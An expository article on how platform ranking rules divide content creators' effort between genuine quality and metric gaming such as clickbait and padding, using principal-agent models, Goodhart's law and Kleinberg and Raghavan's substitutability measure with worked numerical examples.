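# Quality or gaming: how ranking rules divide content creators' effort

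## Rankings, engagement and what viewers enjoy

Online platforms such as YouTube, TikTok and Instagram carry far more content than anyone could look through. A recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each visitor sees, scores every item it considers and puts the highest scores on top. Most large platforms base that score mainly on predicted engagement, as Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). The software estimates how likely a viewer is to click, like, comment on or keep watching an item, and typically weights these estimates and adds them up. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten such behaviours, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive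 Content on Social Media*.

Content creators respond to the score. Exposure brings them income or influence, so they have reason to learn what raises the score and do more of it. Some ways of raising the score make the content better for viewers, and others make it worse. Economists and computer scientists have modeled how the design of the ranking pushes creators toward one or the other.

### Three parties and the order of moves

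The platform first sets a ranking rule, the function that turns signals into a score. A signal is any viewer behaviour or response that the platform can record, such as a click, a minute watched or a survey answer. Engagement is the signal, or weighted sum of signals, that the platform uses as a proxy for enjoyment. Creators then choose what to make. When a viewer arrives, the platform recommends the highest-scoring item that this viewer would accept, and the viewer watches it. The platform records the resulting signals and uses them in the next round of scores.

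Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) study a game of this kind in *Clickbait vs. Quality*. Two or more creators each make one piece of content. A creator receives a fixed reward if the platform recommends their content, but spends the effort of making it whether or not anybody watches.

A video creator with a spare hour can spend it on research, which makes the video more informative, or on a thumbnail (the small preview image) that promises something the video lacks. Both raise clicks, which are the signal in this example. Research is quality effort, written q, which is work that raises both the signal and the viewer's enjoyment. The misleading thumbnail is gaming effort, written g, which is work that raises the signal but leaves enjoyment unchanged or lowers it. YouTube describes the viewer's side in an account of its recommender system. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon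 match clicks on a title and thumbnail that suggest footage, and the platform records the click even though the video shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match.

In the simplest version of the game that Immorlica and colleagues use, everything is linear:

- engagement = q + g
- enjoyment = q − g/t + u0
- cost to the creator = q + γg

u0 is the viewer's enjoyment of content made with no effort, and t is the viewer's tolerance of gaming, so a viewer with high t loses little enjoyment from a given amount of it. γ is the effort a unit of gaming takes relative to a unit of quality. It is below 1 because rewording a title takes less work than checking facts. A viewer whose enjoyment would fall below zero does not watch, and the platform does not recommend the item to that viewer.

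Suppose that gaming takes a fifth as much effort as quality (γ = 0.2), that t and u0 both equal 1, and that an hour of research yields one unit of q.

| Use of the hour | q | g | Engagement | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 minutes research, 20 minutes thumbnail | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| All thumbnail | 0 | 5 | 5 | −4 (viewer leaves) |

The creator's best response is the mix of q and g that brings the highest payoff, given the rule and the other creators' choices. If the creator will spend the full hour either way, no mix does better than the one in the middle row, because it has the highest score possible without losing the viewer. The creator spends forty minutes on quality only because the thumbnail would otherwise drive the viewer away.

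An equilibrium is a set of choices, possibly randomised, in which every creator is making a best response. Two creators are in equilibrium if they both choose the middle row. Each gets half the recommendations, and neither gains by switching alone. A creator who switched to pure research would score 1 against the other's 2.33 and get no recommendations. If both spent the whole hour on research, they would still split the recommendations evenly, and the viewer would enjoy the result.

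In the ranking rule, w denotes the weights on the signals and b denotes incentive strength, which is how steeply a creator's exposure or pay rises with the score.

### Why the platform cannot simply pay for quality

A platform sees a video's engagement but not how the creator spent the time making it. If it could watch the creator at work, it could reward the hour of research and ignore the thumbnail. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, make this point about evaluators in general. A test score goes up when a student learns the material and also when the student cheats, and the teacher cannot tell which from the score alone. Similarly, an engagement of 2.33 in the table may come from an hour divided between research and a misleading thumbnail, or from two hours and twenty minutes of pure research. Immorlica and colleagues analyse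 a platform that ranks by q directly, but they treat this quality ranking as an ideal benchmark, because observable data do not always identify q.

The platform does not observe enjoyment either. Some platforms ask viewers about it, but few answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, a one-question satisfaction survey accompanies about 0.5% of video views and viewers click on fewer than 2% of those surveys, which is less than one answer for every ten thousand views. Platforms fill the gap by training models to predict what viewers would have answered. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically have a correlation of around 0.2 with the real answers. Creators can try to raise their predicted answers, as they can with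 any other signal.

Many platforms also assign items what the industry calls quality scores, for instance from paid raters or from software trained on their ratings. These scores are signals too, because a rater judges the finished item without seeing the hour that went into it. A high q also does not guarantee an enjoyable video, since enough gaming on top of good research can push enjoyment arbitrarily low.

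### Goodhart's law when the measured people respond

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 in work on British monetary policy. People use the name for several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, two of which are easy to confuse in the case of rankings.

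Scores can overstate how much viewers enjoy the top-ranked items even if creators don't change their content in response to the ranking. If a score equals enjoyment plus random error, the items at the top of the list will, on average, have errors that raised their scores. Choosing the item with the highest score is still sensible in that case.

The adversarial version, in which the people being measured act on the measure, is the one that matters for creators. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the "cobra effect" when the evaluator's own reward causes this behavior. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money. In their formal sketch, the agent finds a cause of the metric that was constant or unobserved when the evaluator first studied the metric, and starts to change that cause.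 Thumbnails fit this description. Clicks can be a good guide to what viewers like as long as nobody gains from a misleading thumbnail.

Extending the linear example shows that the link between engagement and enjoyment can break down completely. Suppose three creators have one, two and three hours to spend, and at first none of them games. Their engagement is 1, 2 and 3, the viewer's enjoyment is 2, 3 and 4, and an analyst would find that engagement tracks enjoyment perfectly. The platform then ranks by engagement. Each creator adds gaming until any more would make the viewer leave, so engagement rises to 2.33, 4 and 5.67, and enjoyment falls to zero for all three. The analyst's finding was correct for the old catalogue, but it no longer holds because the creators changed their content in response to the ranking.

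*After One-Click Video* (2026) makes the same point using information theory: when producers optimise for a metric, the mutual information between the metric and true quality falls, so further measurement of the metric reveals less and less about quality. In the paper's toy model of a platform that tries out new videos on a small audience, if the volume of new content triples and every added mass-produced item passes the trial, good content makes up only about 7% of the top pool. That pass rate is close to a worst case.

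Ordinary product testing is poorly suited to detecting how a ranking rule changes what creators make. Platforms usually try a new rule on some of their viewers and compare them with the rest. If the rule governs only a small share of a creator's audience, the creator has little reason to change anything, so the test mostly measures how the rule performs on content made for the old one. Cunningham and colleagues note that the long-running comparisons of engagement-ranked and chronological feeds estimated effects on viewers but not on creators. Effects on creators can matter even to a platform that only wants engagement. Immorlica and colleagues show that ranking by engagement yields the most engagement from a fixed set of content, but can yield less than ranking by quality at equilibrium, when creators have adapted to the rule.

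Creators' responses to a ranking rule can be desirable, and Kleinberg and Raghavan warn against treating every effort to score well as gaming. They cite the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven kinds of test preparation, from working harder to outright cheating, and observes that supporters of testing want to see the first three. A rule that no behaviour can affect leaves nothing to game, but it also gives nobody a reason to improve. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) analyses such a rule, under which the platform shows viewers content from their preferred category regardless of quality. Creators then have no incentive to exert effort, and quality collapses.

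Even work on thumbnails can be either quality or gaming, depending on what it does to the viewer's enjoyment. YouTube (2024) reserves the term "egregious clickbait" for titles and thumbnails that promise what the video does not deliver. An accurate thumbnail saves people from clicking on the wrong video, and YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* gives this as the reason for picking the winner of a creator's thumbnail test by watch time rather than clicks. An hour spent on an accurate thumbnail therefore belongs under q.

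### What "true enjoyment" can mean

All of this depends on viewers' true enjoyment, which nobody records directly. True enjoyment, as opposed to engagement, is how much a viewer values the content on reflection. Researchers and platforms have interpreted this definition in at least three practical ways.

What viewers enjoy can mean what they judge, on reflection, that they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) treat the preferences of a person's forward-looking self as the real ones, so emptying a bowl of potato chips doesn't show that a guest wants more. Milli and colleagues collected such judgements in February 2023 by asking 806 Twitter users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The users did not prefer the political tweets selected for them by the engagement ranking to the most recent ones from accounts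 they followed.

It can also mean satisfaction just after viewing. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" while the video plays, and YouTube counts watch time as valued only if the viewer would give the video four or five stars. Viewers' reflective judgements beforehand seem to match their satisfaction afterwards reasonably well, at least for films. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) finds that on the film-rating site MovieLens, a member's single guess about a film predicts their later rating better than all the machine signals combined, although most members ignored the request to guess.

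The third reading is willingness to return. In a September 2026 interview reported by PPC Land, Todd Beaupré, who directs growth and discovery at YouTube, described the company's objective as long-term value to the viewer, judged by whether people come back. "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value," he said. Evidence from return visits takes a long time to appear. Facebook once removed some of its quality terms, including its demotion of clickbait, for a random group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that the group was more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

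These readings can differ. Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, observes that partisan speech, nudity and hate speech tend to bring users back, unlike clickbait and spam, and that users often express fairly positive attitudes toward such material when asked. None of the three readings measures truth or benefit to society. YouTube concedes, for example, that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. The choice of reading also affects what counts as gaming. Ending each episode on a cliffhanger may be quality work if enjoyment means coming back, but gaming if it means what the viewer would endorse the next morning.

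The formal models mostly avoid this difficulty by assuming that enjoyment is a well-defined number. In their game, Immorlica and colleagues assume that viewers know exactly how much they will enjoy an item before they consume it, and acknowledge that this is a simplification. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) goes further and sets the viewer's utility equal to the quality of the content, with engagement as the proxy for welfare. Gaming cannot arise under that assumption, so the model can cover how hard creators work but not what they work on.

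If enjoyment is well defined but the platform cannot observe it, the problem is one of design. In the example of the spare hour, ranking by q would lead the creator to spend the whole hour on research, but a real platform has only signals such as clicks, minutes watched and survey answers. Which rules based on these signals make a creator's best response raise the viewer's true enjoyment?

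## How one creator divides effort under a single measured reward

The easiest case to analyse has one creator, one signal and a reward that rises linearly with the signal. Economists studied this case for employees long before platforms ranked videos. In their models, an agent works for a principal who cannot see the work being done. Here the principal is a platform that wants viewers to enjoy what they watch, and the agent is a creator with no rivals.

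*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard treatment of an agent with more than one task. In one example, a schoolteacher's pay depends on pupils' test scores. Supporters of such pay expect the teacher to work harder, while opponents expect the teacher to drop whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and good writing, and would prefer a flat salary. In the model, which side is right depends on a few features of the job.

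### The linear model

The agent puts effort e₁, e₂ and so on into different tasks. This costs the agent C(e), with each further unit costing more than the last, and gives the principal a value V(e). The principal cannot see the effort. In the basic version there is one signal per task, equal to the effort on that task plus random noise. Pay consists of a fixed sum s plus a rate b on each signal. Noise makes pay uncertain, and r measures how much the agent dislikes that. The job is then worth this much to the agent:

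s + b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … − C(e) − (r/2) × (variance of pay)

The agent adds effort to a task until one more unit costs exactly what it earns. In symbols, bᵢ = Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the cost of one more unit on task i. The principal anticipates this and picks the rates that maximise the value of the work minus the agent's cost and the burden of risk. The fixed sum s only divides that total between the two parties. The solution is

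b = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹V′

V′ lists the value of one more unit of each task. [Cᵢⱼ] is a table of how effort on one task changes the cost of a further unit on another, Σ holds the variances and covariances of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. If the tasks do not affect each other's cost and the noise terms are unrelated, the formula shrinks to

bᵢ = Vᵢ / (1 + rCᵢᵢσᵢ²)

The rate equals the full value of the task when the signal is exact (σᵢ² = 0) or the agent doesn't mind risk, and it falls as the signal gets noisier or the agent more risk-averse. A creator whose income depends on unpredictable view counts bears a lot of risk, which is a reason for weaker rewards even if that creator never games the measure.

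One reason to use straight-line pay is that it gives people no incentive to manipulate when their results are counted. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, describes a salesperson with a monthly bonus target. Near the end of the month, a salesperson who has already hit the target, or has no hope of hitting it, pushes the remaining sales into the next month. A constant commission removes this temptation because each sale earns the same in either month.

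### A task that leaves no trace in the signal

Suppose now that only the first task has a signal. A maker of history videos can work on telling the story well, which keeps people watching, or on checking sources, which viewers would value on reflection but which no click or minute watched picks up. (Checking of this kind is neither q nor g, since it leaves the signal alone.) If the creator does some of both, the best rate on watch time is

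b = (V₁ − V₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

C₁₂, the cost interaction, is how much a unit of storytelling raises the cost of a further unit of checking. Each extra unit of storytelling displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of checking, so the numerator is the value of a unit of storytelling minus the value of the checking it displaces.

Ignoring noise, if a unit of storytelling is worth 2 to viewers and a unit of checking is worth 1, the best reward rate for watch time is 2 when the two activities don't affect each other. If they compete for the same evenings, so that each unit of storytelling displaces half a unit of checking, the best rate falls to 1.5. They may also help each other, as when a creator who has read the letters and diaries finds the story easier to tell. If each unit of storytelling brings half a unit of checking with it, the best rate is 2.5, which is higher than the direct value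 of storytelling because rewarding watch time also increases checking.

If each unit of storytelling still displaces half a unit of checking, and a unit of checking is worth 4, the best rate is zero. If checking is worth more than 4, the best rate is negative, so the platform should penalise watch time even though it reflects something viewers like. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a negative rate is useless if the agent can freely lower the score, as a creator surely can. The best available rate is then zero, however accurate the measure is.

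Holmström concludes that a principal can encourage hard-to-measure work either by paying for a poor measure of it or by lowering the pay for whatever competes with it. The second method works better the more strongly the tasks compete, and for a creator with a fixed number of hours, they compete almost as strongly as possible.

### When the best reward is zero

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1, a homeowner hires a builder, who can spend time on finishing promptly, which the homeowner can measure, or on care and courtesy, which the homeowner cannot. Apart from pay, the builder cares only about total hours, not how they are divided. The homeowner values both uses of time, but a job done with no care is worth nothing. Under these assumptions, the best contract pays a fixed fee and nothing extra for promptness, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

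The proof does not involve risk and compares three contracts. Under a fixed fee, the builder still works some hours, because work is agreeable up to a point, and does not mind how they are divided. The homeowner can therefore ask for the best division and get a job worth having. If the contract adds even a small reward for promptness, the builder moves every hour from care to promptness, because the builder does not mind the change and earns more by it. With no care, the job is worthless. If the contract instead penalizes promptness, the builder spends no time on it and works fewer hours overall. The homeowner could have had more care under the fixed fee by asking the builder to spend all the hours on it.

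This result depends on the builder working some hours without extra pay. Most earlier models assumed that all work is unpleasant, an assumption Holmstrom and Milgrom deliberately drop. If all work were unpleasant, a builder on a fixed fee would work no hours. A reward for promptness would still produce a worthless job, so "pay nothing" would remain the best advice, but only because no contract would achieve anything. The result also depends on care being essential. If a careless job still had some value, a reward that led to many careless hours could be better than a fee that led to a few careful ones.

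### Effort that raises only the score

Unlike promptness, which had some value to the homeowner, gaming is effort with no value to the principal. The theory for such effort comes from the economist George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). Baker studied contracts that pay for something other than the principal's objective and showed that they generally fall short of the ideal, even when the agent is indifferent to risk. In his model, the agent privately knows when an action will move the measure and when it will move the real output. For example, a creator who notices that any title with a certain celebrity's name draws clicks this week knows what will move the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that choosing differently in different circumstances is formally the same as dividing effort among tasks, so the two models share a structure.

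In a 2002 paper Baker described the mismatch as an angle, a measure that Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, adopt. Make two lists. The list m records how much one unit of each activity raises the signal, and the list v records how much it raises what the principal values. Draw each list as an arrow, and let θ be the angle between them. If the activities have separate costs of the form e²/2, the best reward is

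b = v·m / (|m|² + rσ²) = |v||m| cos θ / (|m|² + rσ²)

where v·m multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up, and |m| is the length of the arrow. If the arrows point the same way, the measure has no distortion. At a right angle cos θ is zero, and so is the best reward. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, adds a useful reading of the angle. When risk does not matter, the best single reward secures a fraction cos²θ of the net value that the principal could get by rewarding v itself. An angle of 45 degrees costs half of that value and an angle of 60 degrees three quarters.

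Take a creator for whom

- engagement = q + 2g
- enjoyment = q − 0.25g
- cost = q²/2 + g²/2

A unit of gaming moves the signal twice as far as a unit of quality and does the viewer some harm (a tolerance t of 4, in the earlier notation). The constant u0 drops out because no reward affects it. No viewer leaves in this example. The creator still does some quality work because each further unit of gaming takes more effort than the one before.

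With a reward b per unit of engagement, the creator maximises b(q + 2g) − q²/2 − g²/2, which gives q = b and g = 2b. Enjoyment is then b − 0.5b = 0.5b, and the creator's cost is 2.5b². The difference, 0.5b − 2.5b², is largest at b = 0.1, where it equals 0.025. If the platform could reward q directly it would set the rate at 1, the creator would choose q = 1 and g = 0, and the net value would be 0.5. The best reward for engagement achieves a twentieth of that. The angle here is about 77 degrees. (The cosine rule gives 4.7% instead of 5% because its benchmark lets g fall below zero.)

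g is twice q at every b, so a stronger reward makes the creator do more of both without changing the ratio between them. To change the ratio, the platform has to change what it measures, for instance by adding a second signal, or change how hard gaming is.

How strong the reward should be depends on how much harm a unit of gaming does:

| Harm per unit of gaming | Best b | Net value at the best b |
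|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.064 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 0 |

Even when gaming is harmless, the effort the creator spends on it eliminates four fifths of the attainable value. At a harm of 0.5, the two units of gaming that accompany each unit of quality cancel its benefit, and at higher levels of harm any positive reward makes viewers worse off.

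The platform has to guess the harm, and the visible damage can be a poor guide. Holmström gives the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank that measured branch managers daily on how many products they sold to existing customers. Some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge, at an estimated cost to customers of about $2.50 per account. But the bank paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström judges the damage to its reputation to be far larger. In the example above, a platform that believes the harm is 0.25 and sets b = 0.1 loses 0.045 if the harm is actually 0.6.

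The result also changes when the costs of quality and gaming interact. Suppose the two compete for the same hours, so that each unit of one adds 0.5 to the cost of a further unit of the other. The creator's best response is then q = 0 and g = 2b, so any reward for engagement, however weak, produces only gaming. With the harm at 0.25, the best b reaches zero once the interaction passes roughly 0.29. If the two activities instead help each other (an interaction of −0.5), the best b is about 0.2, nearly double its value without interaction, and the net value rises to 0.18. Budde therefore warns against relying too heavily on the plain angle. In his example, a measure counts two tasks equally while the principal values only one. The angle implies that the measure should secure half of the attainable value, but it secures three quarters because each task lowers the cost of the other.

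Employers seem to take these considerations into account. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) uses data on incentive contracts for managers of American car dealerships, including indicators of how risky, distorted and open to manipulation each performance measure was. Firms appeared to base the main bonus on the best available measure by these criteria, and the measure's properties helped determine how much weight they gave it.

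### Enjoyment, or enjoyment minus the creator's effort

The best b is 0.1 because the calculation subtracts the creator's cost. If a platform cared only about viewers, a higher b would always be better in this example, because enjoyment is 0.5b. At b = 1, enjoyment is 0.5, ten times its level at b = 0.1, but the creator's cost is 2.5. So when harm is below 0.5, the creator's wasted effort is the only reason to keep the reward weak. When harm is above 0.5, the best b is zero whether or not the creator's cost is subtracted.

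Employers cannot ignore how much effort their employees make, because an employee who has to do more pointless work will want a higher salary. A platform can more easily ignore its creators' effort. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* models a platform that observes quality perfectly, with no gaming. The profit-maximising algorithm still drives out creators of low ability and makes those of middling ability work too hard. Rewards can therefore be too strong for creators even when the measure is accurate.

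If the reward is cash, the platform has its own reason to keep b low. In the example it pays out 5b², twice the creator's cost of effort. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the principal could recover the excess by lowering the fixed sum s, which may be negative. A platform that doesn't charge creators to publish can't recover it, and if it values one unit of enjoyment at one unit of money, its best choice is b = 0.05.

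Viewers' interests alone can also justify a weak reward if harm grows faster than the amount of gaming. One exaggerated title is a small annoyance, but a feed full of them may stop a viewer from trusting any title. If the harm is 0.25g² instead of 0.25g, enjoyment becomes b − b², which peaks at b = 0.5 and falls back to zero at b = 1. Whether actual harm grows this way is an empirical question, and it matters more than the creator's costs to a platform that puts viewers first.

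### From wages to exposure

On a platform, the counterpart of a fixed wage is exposure that doesn't depend on the score, such as showing every acceptable video the same number of times. The analogy holds only in part. If it held fully, Proposition 1 would be an argument for such exposure wherever viewers care most about something that no signal measures.

Many creators would produce little or nothing without a reward, as *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* assumes. The same paper cites evidence that intrinsic motivation matters to people who post on social media, but this supports the analogy only if they enjoy making the content. Someone who posts because they enjoy being watched is working for a reward, and the ranking rule determines how much of it they get. In the numerical example, a creator who enjoys making content enough to supply 0.3 units of quality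 without a reward gives viewers an enjoyment of 0.3 at b = 0. A creator without that enjoyment supplies nothing at b = 0, so a platform with only such creators would have no content.

A platform may also be unable to bring the reward down to zero. Kaarbøe and Olsen note that teachers can have reason to teach to the test even when their pay ignores the results, since good results suggest talent and lead to better pay later. Creators who want sponsors have a similar reason to pursue views. The creator responds to the sum of the platform's reward and the sponsors' reward. If sponsors already pay 0.1 per unit of engagement in the example, the platform's best b is zero, and if they pay more, the platform should penalize engagement.

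Unlike most employees, creators also own a lasting asset, their channel's reputation. Holmstrom and Milgrom use ownership to explain why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed salary. An agent who owns a lasting asset already has a reason to look after it, and might even look after it too much unless pay depends strongly on current output. A creator who expects to live off a channel for years loses some of that reputation with every misleading title, so a strong reward is less dangerous than it would be for an employee. The protection is weaker if the creator can easily start a new channel, or if the platform's ranking gives little weight to whom a viewer has followed.

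An employer can hire selectively instead of keeping incentives weak. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) extends Baker's model to a firm that chooses its manager. When one dimension of the job is hard to measure, the firm does best with a manager who cares about that dimension more than the firm does. It can then tie pay strongly to the dimension it measures well. A news platform could in principle do the same by admitting only creators who are very careful about accuracy. An open platform admits anyone, and strong rewards for engagement will tend to attract people who don't mind gaming.

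The biggest gap in the analogy is that a platform ranks many creators at once, while the homeowner has only one builder. A fixed wage doesn't limit the homeowner's choice, but exposure that ignores the score keeps the platform from using it to show viewers the better videos. In the earlier example with three creators, before any of them gamed, equal exposure would have given viewers an average enjoyment of 3, while ranking by engagement would have selected the video worth 4. The platform also can no longer simply set b, because if only the top-scoring video is recommended, a little more engagement is worth a lot to a creator just behind a rival and nothing to one far behind.

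## Weighting several signals so that quality pays best

With only one signal, a stronger reward increases quality and gaming in the same proportion. A platform that records several signals can change that proportion by choosing how much each one counts. Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when a choice of weights can lead someone to spend all their effort on the work the evaluator wants.

Most of their examples are about students, but one is about a restaurant on a review platform such as Yelp. The owner can buy flattering reviews, which raise the rating, or pay people to check in at the restaurant, which raises the visitor count. Better food raises both. Even if buying reviews is the cheapest way to raise the rating, a platform that counts both ratings and visits may make better food the owner's best investment.

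### The model

A creator has a fixed budget of effort, B, and divides it among several activities. Let xⱼ be the effort that goes into activity j, and let the yield αⱼᵢ be how much one unit of that effort contributes to signal i. The signal is then

Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + … + αₘᵢxₘ)

Yields are zero or positive. The function fᵢ always rises but may flatten out, for example because clicks get harder to win once most interested people have clicked.

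The platform sees the signals but not the effort, and turns the signals into a score. The creator cares only about getting the highest score. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow any score that never falls when a signal rises, provided that some improvement in the signals would always raise it. The creator therefore uses the whole budget. The simplest score of this kind is linear, a weighted sum w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … in which no weight is negative.

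### Research, thumbnails and padding

The classroom example also applies to a creator with one hour to spend. The creator can put that time into research, which is the quality effort, or into a misleading thumbnail or padding, which makes a video longer without adding anything.

| One hour of | Clicks | Watch time |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 2 | 2 |
| Misleading thumbnail | 3 | 0 |
| Padding | 0 | 3 |

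If the platform counts only clicks, an hour spent on the thumbnail beats an hour of research by 3 to 2, and padding wins by the same margin if only watch time counts. With a weight of w₁ on clicks and w₂ on watch time, an hour of research scores 2w₁ + 2w₂, against 3w₁ for the thumbnail and 3w₂ for padding. Research does at least as well as both tricks when neither weight is more than twice the other. With both weights set to 1, research scores 4 and either trick scores 3, because only research raises both signals.

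If research adds only 1 to each signal, a creator does better on both by giving half an hour to each trick, which yields 1.5 clicks and 1.5 units of watch time. Every score that Kleinberg and Raghavan allow is then higher for the tricks, so adjusting the weights can't make research the better choice.

A single trick can have the same effect if it raises both signals. Suppose an hour of research again adds 2 to each signal, while an hour of stirring up outrage adds 2.5. Forty-eight minutes of outrage then raise clicks and watch time as much as an hour of research does, which leaves the creator twelve minutes to spare.

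The platform can solve this by finding a signal that outrage doesn't affect. Suppose an hour of research adds 1 to the survey answers and tricks add nothing. If clicks and watch time each have a weight of 1 and the survey has a weight of w₃, research scores 4 + w₃ and outrage scores 5. Research therefore scores at least as high as outrage when w₃ is at least 1.

### Substitutability

What matters in all these cases is how much effort it takes to replace an hour of quality without lowering any signal. Kleinberg and Raghavan define this amount, the substitutability of quality, as the solution to a linear programme, which is a problem of minimising or maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints:

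κ = the minimum of y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ
subject to α₁ᵢy₁ + α₂ᵢy₂ + … + αₘᵢyₘ ≥ the yield of quality in signal i, for every signal i
and no y below zero

Here yⱼ is the amount of activity j in the replacement. Quality is one of the activities, so an hour of quality can always replace itself and κ is never more than 1. In the table, replacing an hour of research with tricks takes 40 minutes of thumbnails and 40 minutes of padding, which is more than an hour in total, so κ = 1. κ falls to 2/3 if research adds only 1 to each signal, and to 0.8 if research keeps its original values but outrage is available.

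Each additional signal can raise κ but never lower it, because it adds a constraint to the programme. The opposite holds for each additional trick, because it gives the creator another way to replace quality.

If κ is below 1, no allowed score induces any quality effort. Suppose a creator's plan includes some quality effort, and the creator replaces each unit of it with the least amount of other effort that keeps every signal at least as high. The score doesn't fall, and the creator has effort left over. Using that effort raises the score, so the original plan was not a best response.

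If κ equals 1, some linear score makes spending the whole budget on quality a best response. In the proof, the designer chooses weights that maximize the score for an hour of quality, subject to the limit that no activity, including quality, may score more than 1 per hour. Any replacement for that hour does at least as well on every signal, so it scores at least as much. A replacement that takes y hours can score at most y, so the hour of quality can score at most κ. By linear programming duality, the best weights reach κ exactly. When κ is 1, an hour of quality therefore scores 1 under those weights, and no activity scores more per hour.

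In the original example, weights of 1/4 on each signal give research a score of 1 and each trick 0.75. If research adds only 1 to each signal, the best weights are 1/3 on each, which give research a score of 2/3 and each trick 1. So κ is also the largest fraction of the top activity's score that any weighting can give quality.

Neither the budget nor the functions fᵢ affect κ. When a signal flattens out, it flattens equally for quality and for the tricks, so its slope cancels from both sides of the constraint. The weights do have to change to compensate for the flattening. If clicks respond only half as strongly as the yields suggest once the creator has done an hour of research, the platform has to double the weight on clicks, and the acceptable ratio runs from 1 to 4.

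Hermalin and Katz had already published a similar condition in contract theory in 1991, which Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) describe in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*. An employer who pays by results can induce a given action unless some mixture of other actions leads to the same distribution of outcomes with less effort from the worker. The proof also uses duality. Kleinberg and Raghavan's version covers workers who divide their effort among several activities.

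### Asking for more than one kind of good work

A platform may want both research and careful editing. For a set of activities, Kleinberg and Raghavan define κ as the least effort that can replace one unit of effort spread across the set, when that unit is split in the proportions easiest to replace. If κ is 1, the platform can get the creator to divide effort within the set in any way it chooses, and a linear score is enough. If κ is below 1, no allowed score gets the creator to do all the activities at once.

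A platform may be able to get creators to do either of two useful activities alone, but not a mix of both. Suppose an hour of research adds 3 to shares, an hour of editing adds 3 to watch time, and an hour of outrage adds 2 to each. Matching the shares from an hour of research takes an hour and a half of outrage, so the platform can get pure research by giving shares at least twice the weight of watch time, and pure editing by doing the reverse. But a creator who spends half an hour on each adds 1.5 to both signals, and 45 minutes of outrage would do the same.

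A computer can quickly check whether any weights induce a particular division of effort and, if so, find them. Choosing the best division can be much harder. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider a designer who accepts only certain activities and has a concave objective, for example one with diminishing returns to each activity. The problem is easy if κ is 1 for the whole set of acceptable activities, because the designer can pick the best division and then compute the weights. It is also easy if the set is small enough to check every subset.

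In general the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof uses a network in which each point is an acceptable activity and each link is a trick, like outrage in the last example, that raises the signals of both activities it connects. The platform can induce a set of activities only if no two of them are linked. Getting the greatest variety of good work out of a creator therefore means finding the largest set of points with no links between them, a classic NP-hard problem. The task is much easier if the designer is content with any acceptable effort, because finding one acceptable activity with κ = 1 is enough.

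A compromise between good rules can also fail. If the platform wants one specific activity, the average of two sets of weights that work will also work. This makes it practical to search the working weights for, say, those that best fit past data. If the platform would accept any of several activities, the average may not work. In the example with editing, counting only shares induces research and counting only watch time induces editing. Weighting each by 1/2 induces outrage, which scores 2 while research and editing score 1.5. Two product teams, each with a rule that works, could therefore agree on a compromise that induces gaming.

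In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) find much the same for rules that accept or reject people. When the designer wants to encourage a single feature and effort costs fall within a certain range, the set of good rules is convex, meaning that any weighted average of good rules is also good. The set is generally not convex when the designer wants to encourage more than one feature.

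### Penalising complaints

Requiring that the score never fall when a signal rises excludes some rules that would work. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) shows what an employer gives up under a similar restriction, that pay may never fall as results improve. Without the restriction, the employer can get a worker to take any action unless some mix of other actions produces exactly the same results with less effort. With it, the employer also fails if a mix that takes less effort produces better results.

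Suppose an hour of research again adds 2 clicks and 2 units of watch time, while an hour of spreading a celebrity rumour adds 4 clicks and 3 units of watch time. Forty minutes of rumour do at least as well as an hour of research on both signals, so no allowed score will lead the creator to do research. A score that subtracts clicks, 1.5 × watch time − clicks, gives an hour of research 1 and an hour of rumour 0.5. But clicks are easy to shed, and if creators can use dull titles to do so without losing watch time, the rumour scores higher again.

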